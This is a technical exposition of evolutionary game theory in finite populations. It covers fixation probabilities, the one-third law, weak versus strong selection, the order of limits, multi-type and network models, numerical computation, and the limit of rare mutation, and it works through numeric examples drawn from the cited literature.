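John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the usual definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Strategy B is an ESS against A if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. In the running example, B is an ESS because d = 2 and b = 1. In an infinite population, A therefore declines when it is rare and never becomes common.

In a finite population it does not. The running game at N = 100 and δ = 0.001 is a counterexample, because selection opposes A's invasion and yet favours its fixation. Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition for a population of size N, which they call ESS_N. Strategy B must meet two conditions:

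1. A single A player has lower fitness than the B players: b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2).
2. A single A player takes over less often than a neutral mutant: ρ_A < 1/N. Under weak selection, this means a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

In the running game, B always meets the first condition, but under weak selection it meets the second only when N is below 5. At N = 2, only B is an ESS_N, and at N = 3 and N = 4 both strategies are. At N = 5, ρ_A equals 1/N to first order, and from N = 6 only A is an ESS_N. So in large populations, being an ESS in the usual sense is necessary but not sufficient for being an ESS_N. In small populations it is neither, because a strategy that is not an ESS can still be an ESS_N.

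The second condition can fail by a wide margin when selection is strong. Suppose that fitness equals payoff, that B earns nothing against A, and that A earns an enormous amount against A. A lone A player then has to replace only one B player before dying, since two A players are so fit that they are almost certain to take over. Nowak and colleagues show that in a large population this happens with probability b/(b + d). With b = 1 and d = 2, a strategy that cannot invade would take over in one third of cases. However, the payoff A earns against A must grow with N to sustain this probability, because for any fixed payoffs and selection strength the probability falls to zero as N grows.

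Selection can oppose the invasion of mutants but favour their fixation, even when the mutants differ only slightly from everybody else. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, studied groups whose members make costly contributions to a shared benefit. For any population size, they found benefit and cost functions that produce this result when mutants contribute a slightly different amount.

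The cost and benefit functions must meet a condition that becomes stricter as the population grows. In a population of 1,000 that plays in groups of five, the curvature of the cost function, after a small adjustment for population size, must exceed that of the benefit function by less than 0.8%. Molina and Earn also proved that, for some games, the discrepancy disappears once the population is large enough. For other games, the outcome depends on the rule by which fitness affects reproduction, however large the population is.

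### How far the result depends on the update rule

In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) compared two families of rules. The first consists of Moran processes in which fitness can be any increasing function of δ × payoff. In the second, an individual copies another's strategy with a probability that increases with the other's payoff minus its own.

To first order in the selection strength δ, Moran and copying processes give the same fixation formula apart from a constant multiplying δ. For a Moran process with a baseline fitness of 1, this constant is the slope of the fitness function at zero. For a copying process, it is twice the slope of the copying probability at zero, divided by the probability of copying someone with an equal payoff. A rule that is twice as sensitive to payoffs therefore gives the same result at half the δ. The one-third law doesn't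 depend on the constant, as long as it is positive.

The law also holds in Wright's model. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite a more general proof by Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret. The proof covers processes in which, for a large neutral population, lines of descent traced backwards merge only two at a time. This excludes populations in which one individual's offspring can make up a sizeable share of the next generation. The law also applies on some networks once the payoffs are adjusted.

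Once δ is rescaled, the copying processes do not differ from one another until third order, but Moran processes already differ at second order. Their second-order term depends on the curvature of the fitness function and on the payoffs themselves, whereas the first-order term depends only on payoff differences.

Adding 10 to every payoff in the running game leaves the first-order result unchanged, but in the four-member population with δ = 0.1, it raises the fitness of B from 1.2 to 2.2 and that of a lone A from 1.1 to 2.1. The first step ratio drops from 1.091 to 1.048, so the same payoff difference has about half the effect. With exponential fitness, e^(δ × payoff), the ratio is 1.105 with or without the added 10. The Moran process with exponential fitness has the same fixation probabilities, at any selection strength, as the Fermi process, a widely used copying process.

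Wu and colleagues also constructed rules that violate the one-third law. For example, if fitness is 1 + (δ × payoff)³, the first-order and second-order terms are both zero, and the sign of the third-order term generally doesn't change at x* = 1/3. Such a rule requires fitness to be insensitive to small payoffs, so it is a rather artificial exception.

Other exceptions come from changing the model's assumptions. In *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018), individuals respond to a function of their payoffs. If that function's linear coefficient is negative, the law reverses and A is favoured when the balance point is above 1/3. In simulations from *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), the population grows while the mutant spreads, and stronger selection can raise A's fixation probability even when the balance point is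 at 1/3 or higher.

The first-order approach also works for more than two types, where the exact formula doesn't apply because a single number can't describe the population's state. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) derives the fixation probability for a coordination game with three types. The result agrees closely with a million simulated runs.

### Is selection weak in practice?

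Weak selection has a long history in genetics, where it is widely accepted that most mutations change fitness only slightly. For social learning, Wu and colleagues interpret it as imitation that is mostly random, with a slight preference for copying successful people. They cite an experiment on behavioural games in which some aspects of how people changed strategy fitted this description. A single game is also usually only one of many influences on an individual's success.

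Selection can also be weak because the two strategies are nearly alike. A mutant who contributes 1% more to a shared project than everybody else will earn almost the same as they do, however important the project is. The payoffs a, b, c and d are then close together, so selection is weak without any assumption about δ.

One objection to assuming weak selection is that many of the choices people study with these models, such as whether to cooperate or defect, have large consequences. The assumption also requires Nδ to be far below 1, so δ must be very small in a large population. Numerical examples in Altrock and Traulsen suggest that the expansion in δ converges only when δ is at most of order 1/N, so adding more terms would not make it work for much stronger selection.

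The first-order formula can be very misleading outside its range. In the running game with N = 100 and δ = 0.1, it gives ρ_A ≈ 0.027, nearly three times the neutral value, while the exact probability is 0.0082, below the neutral value. According to the diffusion formula, A's advantage in a large population peaks at Nδ ≈ 2.5, where A takes over about 19% more often than a neutral mutant, and becomes a disadvantage once Nδ passes about 6.5.

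In the earlier example from Taylor and colleagues, where fitness equals payoff, selection favours A's takeover only for N from 10 to 76. The balance point is 2/9, and weak selection would favour A's takeover in every population larger than six.

Part of the law still holds under stronger selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues argue that in a coordination game with small δ, strategy A is never favoured to take over if its balance point is above 1/3, whatever the value of Nδ. As Nδ increases, the balance point must be closer to zero for A to be favoured. A balance point below 1/3 is therefore necessary for A to take over more often than a neutral mutant, but it is sufficient only when selection is weak.

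## Why can weak selection still be hard to solve?

Weak selection is easy to solve for two types in a well-mixed population. The exact formula covers every selection strength, and under weak selection it reduces to a sum of payoffs simple enough to calculate by hand. The problem gets harder when the population is also very large, when there is a third type, or when individuals interact only with their neighbours.

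### The order of the limits

The one-third law combines two limits, weak selection (δ → 0) and large population size (N → ∞). Sample and Allen showed that the result can depend on which limit comes first.

If we take the weak-selection limit first, we make δ small enough for each population size before looking at larger populations, so Nδ stays small. If we take the large-population limit first, we fix δ and let N increase before looking at smaller values of δ, so Nδ grows without bound, however small δ is.

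For a mutant with a constant advantage s, the fixation probability is approximately 1/N + s/2 if the weak-selection limit is taken first, and approximately s if the large-population limit is taken first. With s = 0.001 and N = 100, the exact value is 0.0105. The first formula gives this value, but the second is too low by a factor of ten. With the same s and N = 100,000, the exact value is 0.0010, so the second formula is accurate and the first gives only about half the correct value.

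With constant fitness, both orders at least agree that selection favours the mutant whenever s is above zero. In a game they can disagree about that too. Leaving ties aside, these are the conditions that Sample and Allen derived:

| | Weak selection first | Large population first |
|---|---|---|
| A takes over more often than a neutral mutant | a + 2b > c + 2d | b > d and a + b ≥ c + d |
| A takes over more often than B | a + b > c + d | a + b > c + d |

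The running game satisfies the one-third law but fails the large-population condition, because b (1) is less than d (2). So weak selection favours A's takeover in one limit and opposes it in the other, although the comparison between A and B has the same result in both.

The conclusion changes if we hold δ at 0.001 in the running game and increase N. A neutral mutant would have a value of 1 in the last column.

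| N | Nδ | N × ρ_A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.015 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.00003 |

With a smaller δ, ρ_A still falls far below 1/N, but only in larger populations. At δ = 0.0001, a population must be ten times as large as at δ = 0.001 to reach the same Nδ.

With a larger δ, the collapse happens at a smaller N. Exponential fitness makes the exact formula easy to evaluate. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, its terms start at 1, rise to about 280,000 when a quarter of the population plays A, and then fall. They add up to about 35 million, so ρ_A is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻³ for a neutral mutant. The first-order formula gives 0.018, which is about 600,000 times too high. B's fixation probability is even lower, around 10⁻⁵¹, so a single A mutant is still more likely to fix than a single B mutant.

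The large-population condition takes the form it does because, when N is very large and δ is fixed, a lone A player is like a mutant with a constant advantage of δ(b − d). If b is greater than d, A establishes itself with a probability of about δ(b − d). Otherwise it has practically no chance. Once established, A takes over if it dominates B.

In a coexistence game, A can still die out after it becomes established. The population settles near the balance point and stays there for a very long time before one of the strategies dies out. A will almost certainly survive if the balance point is above 1/2, and has an even chance if it is exactly 1/2, which is where the condition a + b ≥ c + d comes from. Chalub and Souza find the same threshold of 1/2 when δ shrinks as N grows, but more slowly than 1/N.

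The two orders therefore also give different results for coexistence games with a balance point between 1/3 and 1/2. For example, the balance point is 0.4 when a = 2, b = 4, c = 5 and d = 2. Selection then favours A's takeover if the weak-selection limit comes first, but opposes it if the large-population limit comes first.

No coordination game can meet the large-population condition, because b is less than d in all of them. Sample and Allen point out that if B is an ESS in the usual sense, A cannot take over more often than a neutral mutant in this limit.

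The limits can be combined in infinitely many ways between these two extremes. One is to hold Nδ fixed while N grows, which gave the threshold of about 6.5 for the running game. A real population has one N and one δ, so in practice we need to know how large Nδ is.

Even taking the large-population limit of the exact formula requires some care. Antal and Scheuring approximated a sum by an integral, and Sample and Allen found that this gives a wrong answer in one borderline case, coexistence games in which the ratio of the two fixation probabilities neither grows nor shrinks exponentially with N. When fitness equals payoff and a = e, b = 2e, c = d = 4 (where e ≈ 2.718), the approximation gives a limiting fixation probability of 0.132, but the correct value is 0.167.

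### Why the exact formula fails for three types

With three types, we need two numbers instead of one to describe the population, such as how many individuals are A and how many are B. Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies*, arrange the states as points on a triangular mesh. At each corner only one type is left, along each side one type is missing, and inside the triangle all three are present. Any type can replace any other, so the process can move from an inside point to any of six neighbouring points.

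A's chance of taking over must still equal its average one step later. For two types, this rule linked the gain from each extra A player to the gain before it, so we could calculate the gains in order from the first. On the mesh, the same rule gives an equation containing the values at six neighbours. Knowing some of those values doesn't determine the rest, so we can't work through the points in order and have to solve all the equations together. The exact formula gives the values on the sides of the triangle, where only two types remain, which makes this a boundary-value problem.

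Counting only A players and ignoring the difference between B and C doesn't help, because whether A is more likely to gain or lose a member generally depends on how many of the others are B and how many are C. The same number of A players can therefore have many different step ratios.

For N = 100, the triangle has 4,851 interior points, each with an unknown fixation probability. Ferreira and Neves proved that the equations have exactly one solution, and found upper and lower bounds by comparing the three-type process with two-type processes, for which the exact formula works. The bounds are informative when a strategy is the unique best reply to itself and already close to fixation, but much less so when the other strategies can easily displace it. In an example about cooperation, the bounds show that cooperators in a large enough population take over with a probability close to 1 from a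 wide range of starting mixtures.

A full classification for three types is much further off than it was for two. The replicator equation has four kinds of behaviour for two strategies, apart from the neutral case, and 47 for three. Ferreira and Neves analysed one of the 47.

### Starting from the neutral answer

In a neutral population, a type's fixation probability is its starting frequency, however many types there are. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* starts from this result and calculates the first correction due to selection, which avoids solving for every point of the mesh.

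The easiest case is constant fitness. Let φ_i be the probability that type i takes over (the subscript now stands for a type, not for a number of individuals). Let x_i be its starting frequency and 1 + s_i its fitness, and let s̄ = x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … be the population's mean advantage. In one step, weak selection changes the frequency of type i by an average of

(x_i/N)(s_i − s̄).

Now write φ_i = x_i + c_i, where c_i is the correction we want. Since φ_i must equal its own average one step later, the average change in c_i has to cancel the average change in x_i. The correction is already small, so to first order we can calculate its average change as if the population were neutral:

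average neutral change in c_i = −(x_i/N)(s_i − s̄)

To find a c_i with this property, we can rewrite x_i(s_i − s̄) as the sum of x_i x_k(s_i − s_k) over all other types k. In a neutral population, each product x_i x_k shrinks on average by a fraction 2/N² per step, because at least one of the two types eventually disappears. The whole sum therefore shrinks on average by the same fraction.

This suggests trying c_i = K x_i(s_i − s̄), where K is a constant. Its average neutral change is −(2K/N²) x_i(s_i − s̄), which matches the requirement if K = N/2. The correction is also zero when type i is absent or has already taken over, as it should be. The result is

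φ_i = x_i + (N x_i/2)(s_i − s̄).

Selection therefore raises a type's chance of fixation if the type is fitter than the average of the starting population, however many types there are. For a single mutant among residents of one type, the formula gives 1/N + s/2 when N is large, which matches the earlier result from taking the weak-selection limit before the large-population limit.

One of the paper's examples has four types, each making up a quarter of a population of 100. If s₁ is 0, the mean advantage s̄ is −0.0025, and the formula gives:

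| Type | Advantage s_i | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.344 |
| 3 | −0.005 | 0.219 |
| 4 | −0.010 | 0.156 |

Weaker competitors can raise a type's chance of taking over. Type 1's chance is above the neutral 0.25, even though type 2 is fitter, because types 3 and 4 lower the average fitness. If the population contained only types 1 and 2, with 50 individuals each, type 1 would take over with probability 0.44, below its neutral 0.5.

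To test the formula, the researchers simulated the four-type process 100,000 times for each of several values of s₁. With that many runs, the typical sampling error is about 0.0014, far less than the difference between 0.281 and 0.25. The simulations agreed closely with the formula, even for values of s₁ above 1/N, where the formula was not guaranteed to work.

### Games with three or more types

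In a game, the advantages s_i depend on the current frequencies. The method still works if the advantages are polynomials in those frequencies, as they are for ordinary payoff tables. The correction is then also a polynomial. We can write it with unknown coefficients, substitute it into the equation for the average neutral change, and solve for the coefficients.

The number of coefficients doesn't depend on N. With M types and payoffs of degree d in each frequency (d is not itself a payoff), finding one type's fixation probability takes at most (d + 2)^(M−1) coefficients. The table compares this bound with the number of inside points for linear payoffs (d = 1).

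| Types | N | Unknowns in the exact problem | Unknowns under weak selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 4,851 | at most 9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 498,501 | at most 9 |
| 4 | 100 | 156,849 | at most 27 |
| 10 | 100 | about 1.7 trillion | at most 19,683 |

A computer can easily solve 4,851 equations, especially when each contains only a few unknowns. For three types in a small population, the method is therefore useful mainly because it produces a formula. With ten types, it can make an otherwise impossible calculation feasible.

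The paper's coordination game gives each type a fitness of 1 + s_i x_i, so that every type does better as it becomes more common. With three types, the solution for type 1 simplifies to

φ₁ = x₁ + (N x₁/6)[s₁(1 − x₁²) − s₂(x₂ + x₂²) − s₃(x₃ + x₃²)].

Suppose type 1 is very rare. If everyone else is type 2, the bracket is close to s₁ − 2s₂, so selection favours type 1 if s₁ is more than twice s₂, which is the one-third law again. If the others are instead split evenly between types 2 and 3, and those two have the same s, then s₁ only needs to be more than 1.5 times as large. The threshold is lower because neither resident type gets the full benefit of being common.

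The last example concerns two types that help each other. Type 1 has fitness 1 + s₂x₂ and type 2 has fitness 1 + s₁x₁, while type 3 has a constant advantage. To isolate the effect of the partnership, the paper compares this population with one that has the same starting mixture, but in which type 2 neither gives nor receives help. If s₁ and s₂ have the same value s, the partnership changes type 1's fixation probability by

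N s x₁x₂(1 − 2x₁)/6.

Type 2 helps type 1 if type 1 starts below half of the population, and harms it otherwise. The two types help each other against type 3, but only one of them can take over in the end, and when type 1 is common, it strengthens type 2, its remaining competitor.

One proposal is to measure this effect in a competition experiment with microbes. But with N = 100, s = 0.01, x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.4, the partnership raises type 1's chance of fixation by only 0.008. To separate this difference from chance by two standard errors, an experimenter would need about 20,000 populations with the partnership and another 20,000 without it.

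The method works only when fitness differences are no larger than about 1/N and everyone interacts with everyone else. Payoffs that aren't polynomials must first be approximated by polynomials, which adds further error. The paper lists stronger selection and structured populations as the next problems to tackle.

### When only neighbours interact

In a structured population, the positions of the A players matter as well as their number. Each of the N positions may hold an A or a B player, so there are up to 2^N states. For N = 50, that is more than a quadrillion. Symmetry reduces the number on some networks, such as a ring, but not on most.

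Sample and Allen cite a 2015 proof by Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak that calculating the fixation probability is PSPACE-hard for arbitrary networks when selection isn't weak. This means the calculation is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

Weak selection makes the problem much easier. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) gives a first-order formula for the fixation probability of one of two types, A, on any fixed structure and from any starting arrangement. The formula adds a correction to A's neutral chance of taking over, which depends on the positions its players occupy. The correction is the average effect of selection on A at each step, summed over the history of a neutral population until one type is gone.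 The correction for constant fitness in the previous sections is a sum of the same kind.

Evaluating the sum requires knowing only how often certain small sets of positions are all occupied by A players, not how often the population visits each of the 2^N states. Both positions in a pair hold A players now if the individuals they came from one step earlier were A players. For a newborn, that earlier individual is its parent, and for a survivor, it is the same individual. A pair therefore traces back to at most two individuals, and to only one if both descend from the same parent. This means the equation for a pair involves only pairs and single positions, so the equations form a closed system that leaves out nearly all the information about the full state.

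The size of the sets we have to follow depends on the payoffs. Pairs are enough if each A player has a fixed effect on payoffs that adds to the effects of the others. In the running game, two A players who meet earn more than the sum of their separate effects, so we need sets of three.

If the effects involve up to D individuals at a time, the number of equations grows like N^(D+1), and the time to solve them by standard methods grows like N^(3(D+1)). For N = 50, pairs require roughly 2,500 equations and 16 billion arithmetic operations, which a modern computer can do in seconds. Sets of three require roughly 125,000 equations and 2 quadrillion operations, which is slow but possible. If payoffs depended on the entire population at once, D would grow with N, and the solving time would again grow exponentially.

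For some networks, the equations reduce to a formula. In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost to give its neighbours a benefit, and a defector does nothing. Suppose that everybody has k neighbours, that payoffs are averages over those neighbours, and that the population follows the death-first rule. A single cooperator then takes over with probability

ρ ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N)[benefit × (N/k − 2) − cost × (N − 2)],

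wherever it starts. With N = 100 and k = 4, selection favours its takeover if the benefit is more than 4.26 times the cost. As N grows, this threshold approaches k. If everybody is a neighbour of everybody else, the benefit is multiplied by a negative number, and selection opposes cooperation however large the benefit is.

Researchers often rank networks by the benefit-to-cost ratio above which weak selection favors cooperation, and treat the network with the lower threshold as better for cooperation. McAvoy and Allen give a counterexample with two networks of 50 individuals, where the threshold is 2.23 on the first and 3.03 on the second. When the benefit is 10 and the cost is 1, weak selection helps cooperators more on the second network, despite its higher threshold. At δ = 0.001, their fixation probability is about 0.0224 on the first network and 0.0227 on the second, compared with 0.02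 for a neutral mutant. The threshold is only the point where selection begins to help cooperators, and finding how much it helps them requires the full first-order calculation.

These results apply to a given population size. Extending them to very large populations would again require deciding how N and δ change together, and McAvoy and Allen leave that problem open.

### What a computer can do instead

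If we only need a numerical answer, we can often get it without assuming weak selection. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares evaluating the exact formula, solving the equations for all states at once, and simulating the process many times.

For two types in a well-mixed population, the exact formula is the best choice. Recalculating every product of step ratios from the beginning takes 499,500 evaluations for N = 1,000, but multiplying the previous product by the next ratio takes only 999. The running time is then proportional to N and doesn't depend on the game or the selection strength. The first-order approximation is generally no faster to compute, so the reason to use it is that it shows which payoffs matter.

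Strong selection can still cause numerical overflow. In the running game with exponential fitness, N = 1,000 and δ = 10, the largest product is about e^1254, but standard double-precision arithmetic can only hold numbers up to about e^710. Working with logarithms avoids the problem.

For two types, solving the equations for all states is just as fast in principle, though somewhat slower in practice. It also works for other processes, including Wright's model and processes with several types or on networks. But it takes more computation as the number of states grows, so for a network without useful symmetries the method is limited to small populations.

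Simulation doesn't need a list of all the states, so it can handle large networks and many types at any selection strength. Its weakness is sampling error, which matters more under weak selection because the effect is so small. In the running example with N = 100 and δ = 0.001, A takes over with probability 0.01015 instead of the neutral 0.01. It would take about 1.8 million runs for that difference to be twice the standard error, and about a hundred times as many if δ were ten times smaller.

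Very rare events are also hard to estimate by simulation. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and exponential fitness, A would take over about once in 35 million runs, whereas the exact formula gives the probability almost instantly.

The length of each run also depends on the game. To save time, Hindersin and colleagues recommend skipping the steps in which an individual replaces another of its own type, and drawing at random how many such steps to skip. This doesn't remove the worst delays. In a coexistence game with a large population or strong selection, a single run may last so long that the programmer has to set a limit and stop it before either strategy has taken over.

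## When are mutations rare enough for fixation probabilities to decide the outcome?

When mutation continues, no type takes over permanently. Fixation probabilities can still determine the long-run share of time the population is in each state, provided each mutant's lineage has usually died out or taken over before the next mutant appears.

### The two-strategy result

Suppose the population is all-B. An A mutant appears with probability u/2 per step, and its lineage takes over with probability ρ_A. If mutation is rare enough, the takeover takes up a negligible part of the total time, so we can treat the population as jumping from all-B to all-A with probability (u/2)ρ_A per step. It jumps back with probability (u/2)ρ_B. The jumps have to alternate, so in the long run there are equally many in each direction:

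(share of time at all-B) × ρ_A = (share of time at all-A) × ρ_B

The mutation probability has cancelled. Since the two shares add up to 1,

share of time at all-A = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B).

In the running game with N = 100 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 52.4%. With δ = 0.1 it is 99.9%, although both fixation probabilities are below the neutral 1/N. Only their ratio matters, so a strategy can make up the whole population nearly all the time even if its mutants rarely fix, as long as the other strategy's mutants fix much less often.

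The mutation probability u determines how often the population moves between all-A and all-B. If u is 2 × 10⁻⁵, an offspring switches strategy with probability 10⁻⁵, and an all-B population of 100 produces an A mutant about once in 1,000 generations. At δ = 0.001, roughly one in 99 of these mutants takes over, so the population stays all-B for nearly 100,000 generations on average. Halving u doubles that time but doesn't change the share of time spent in each state. If u is exactly 0, the population never moves between the states and the formula no longer applies.

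Rare mutation also removes an ambiguity about what it means for selection to favour a type. In *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure*, Allen and McAvoy (2018) compared four criteria for which of two types selection favours. One uses fixation probabilities, one uses the average frequency over time, and two use the expected change in frequency due to selection. Allen and McAvoy proved that all four agree in the limit of rare mutation, for any fixed spatial structure and for both sexual and asexual reproduction.

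### More than two strategies

The same reasoning works for n strategies. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that the long run can be calculated as follows:

1. For each pair of strategies i and j, find the probability that a single j player takes over a population of i players. Only two strategies are present, so the exact two-strategy formula applies.
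2. Multiply it by the probability that an i player's offspring is a j player, which is u/n under this report's mutation rule. The product is the chance per step of jumping from all-i to all-j.
3. Find the shares of time for which the population leaves each uniform state as often as it arrives there.

This is a Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends only on its current one, and it has one state for each strategy. The theorem requires that a lost strategy can return only by mutation, that without mutation the population always ends up with a single strategy, and that two mutants in the same step are much rarer than one. The Moran process meets all three conditions. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof that covers a somewhat wider class of processes.

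As mutation becomes rarer, the share of time with two strategies present shrinks in proportion to the mutation probability, and the share with three or more shrinks faster. The dynamics when three strategies are present together therefore don't affect the limit, which makes the calculation much smaller. With three strategies and N = 100, the chain has three states instead of the 5,151 in the full process.

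Assuming rare mutations reduces the number of states even more in games with distinct roles, such as sender and receiver, where each role has its own population. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, give the example of two populations of 20 with four strategies each. The full process has about three million states, but only 16 of them are uniform in both populations. The fixation probabilities are also simpler because a mutant's relative fitness stays constant as it spreads. Its opponents all belong to the other population, which remains uniform during that time.

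Fudenberg and Imhof worked through a Moran process in which fitness equals payoff and each of three strategies is the best reply to itself:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy 2 earns | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 earns | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

With N = 10, the population spends 72% of its time at all-1, 6% at all-2 and 22% at all-3. With N = 50, it spends 92% at all-3 and nearly all the rest at all-1. These figures assume that every mutation is equally likely. If players of strategy 2 mutate a hundred times less often than the others, the share of time spent at all-2 rises from 6% to 87% at N = 10, because the population takes a hundred times longer to leave that state. At N = 50 the share is still only 0.4%, because the fixation probabilities differ by far more than a factor of a hundred.

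### How rare is rare?

The theorem describes the limit as the mutation probability approaches zero, but in a real population that probability is nonzero. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, calculated the approximation's error for two strategies. In their model, a mutant always switches strategy, so their mutation probability μ corresponds to u/2 here.

The error is the total variation distance between the true stationary distribution and the approximate one. This distance is half the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the shares of time that the two distributions assign to each state. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. An error of 0.05 means that the approximate share of time spent in any set of states and the approximate average frequency of A are each off by at most five percentage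 points.

For two strategies the true distribution is available exactly. In the long run, the count of A must rise from j − 1 to j as often as it falls from j to j − 1, so

share of state j = share of state j − 1 × T⁺(j − 1) / T⁻(j).

The chain of ratios starts with T⁺(0) = μ, so every mixed state has a share proportional to μ when μ is small. Wu and colleagues differentiated all the shares with respect to μ at μ = 0, which gives the error to first order. The error comes partly from the time spent in mixed states and partly from a shift in the balance between the two uniform states.

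Wu and colleagues found that, for every game that isn't a coexistence game, a μ below about 1/(N ln N) is sufficient for fixation probabilities to decide the outcome. More precisely, for any tolerated error ε, it is enough for μ to be below ε divided by a quantity that grows like N ln N. The proof covers the Fermi process, the copying rule mentioned earlier, and they state that it carries over to Moran processes in which fitness is a smooth increasing function of payoff.

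The N ln N comes from the average number of steps that a mutant's lineage takes to die out or take over. The share of time spent in mixed states is roughly μ times this average, which is about N ln N for a neutral mutant in the Moran process, as given earlier.

Earlier work used a stricter rule, that μN² should be far below 1. That rule makes sense if no second mutant may appear during a takeover, since a neutral mutant that takes over does so in N(N − 1) steps on average. But only one in N neutral mutants takes over, so these long takeovers add N − 1 steps to the average lifetime of a lineage. For N = 1,000, the older rule is more than a hundred times stricter than necessary.

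In the neutral case, the bound on the error is

8N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)) × μ,

which is about 4,140μ for N = 100. An error below 0.05 is therefore guaranteed if μ is under about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or u under 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. That is one mutant in more than 800 generations.

This figure is cautious. Without the simplifications that make the proof general, the same formulas give a neutral error only a quarter as large as the bound, so the error reaches 0.05 at a μ of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. In the Moran process μ can be twice as large, about 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, because neutral players in the Fermi process copy each other only half the time, so their lineages last twice as long. With selection, a computer can also evaluate the bound directly, rather than to an order of magnitude, for any process that changes one individual at a time, because the bound then consists of sums.

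### Why coexistence games are different

In a coexistence game, selection keeps returning the population to a mixture, so a mutant's lineage can survive for a very long time without taking over. The population may therefore be mixed most of the time even if mutants appear extremely rarely.

Suppose each strategy earns 2 against the other and 1 against itself, so the balance point is 1/2. The table gives values for the Moran process with exponential fitness, e^(δ × payoff), and N = 100. The last column shows how small the switching probability μ must be to keep the time spent in mixtures to about 5%.

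| Nδ | Average time until a mutant's lineage dies out or takes over | μ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 518 steps | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 568 steps | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | about 1,900 steps | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | about 2 trillion steps | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

In the last row, mutations would have to be so rare that all-A and all-B populations each lasted hundreds of billions of generations before a mutant appeared. I can't think of a population for which that is a sensible assumption.

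Wu and colleagues proved that, with selection strength held fixed, μ must be below a quantity of order N^(−1/2) e^(−N) in a coexistence game. This condition may not be sufficient. The e^(−N) describes how the threshold depends on population size, but it can't be used to calculate the threshold because the full exponent also contains a factor that depends on the payoffs and the selection strength. In the game above, the exponent is Nδ/4.

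That factor also explains the first rows of the table. Under weak selection, where Nδ is of order 1, the exponential is also of order 1 (1.3, for example), however large N is. The pull towards the balance point is then too weak to hold the population there against drift, so the threshold returns to order 1/(N ln N) for all games, including coexistence games.

Takeovers can also be quick in small populations if the game only just qualifies as a coexistence game. In numerical examples from Antal and Scheuring, the payoffs are b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, and a is slightly below 3. Takeovers in small populations can then be faster than neutral ones, and takeover time grows exponentially only at larger N.

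No comparable theorem exists for more than two strategies. Wu and colleagues "optimistically speculate" that 1/(N ln N) is still sufficient if no mixture of two or more strategies is stable.

### Strong selection with rare mutation

When mutation is rare, the formula for the share of time at all-A holds at any selection strength, so it can also be used to study strong selection. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, analysed the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff. They call a strategy favoured if the population spends more than half its time with everyone playing it, and selected if that share approaches 1 as N grows.

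Since ρ_A/ρ_B is a product of fitness ratios, its logarithm is a sum, which for large N is close to N times the difference between two integrals:

∫₀¹ ln[b + (a − b)x] dx − ∫₀¹ ln[d + (c − d)x] dx

A is selected if the difference is positive, and B if it is negative. Apart from borderline cases, the population therefore ends up spending nearly all its time at one strategy, even in a coordination game. A dominant strategy is always selected in large populations. In small populations, spite can favour a dominated strategy A if b > c.

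When selection is weak, the logarithms are nearly linear and the comparison reduces to risk dominance. Strong selection can reverse the outcome. Suppose fitness equals payoff, with a = 16, b = 8, c = 1 and d = 24. Strategy B is risk dominant and earns more against itself than A does, but A is selected, and already at N = 10 the population spends 94% of its time at all-A. This is because a lone B player among A players has a fitness of 1 against their 16, a much larger proportional disadvantage than that of a lone A player among B players, who has 8 against 24. If fitness is instead 1 + δ × payoff, B is selected when δ is below about 0.037.

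With three strategies, the outcome can also differ from the replicator equation's prediction because at most two strategies are present at once when mutations are rare. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine three languages. Speakers of language 1 earn 10 with each other and 1 with anyone else, while speakers of languages 2 and 3 earn between 7 and 9 with anyone who speaks either of those two languages. Under the replicator equation, language 2 wins from the largest share of starting mixtures, 35% against 31% for language 1, partly because its speakers can talk to speakers of language 3. With rare mutation, large populations speak language 1, because a population of language 1 speakers is the hardest to displace.

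These results describe the very long run. In the running example, with fitness equal to payoff and N = 100, the population is eventually about 20 trillion times as likely to be all-A as all-B. But a population that starts as all-B must first wait for an A mutant whose descendants take over, and only about 2 in 100,000 A mutants achieve this. If the mutation rate μ is 10⁻⁵, the wait is about 50 million generations on average.

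For coexistence games, the order of the limits matters again. Fudenberg and colleagues let the mutation probability go to zero before N grows, so their population is always uniform, even in these games. They point out that if the mutation probability is small but fixed, a large population would probably stay near the mixed balance point.

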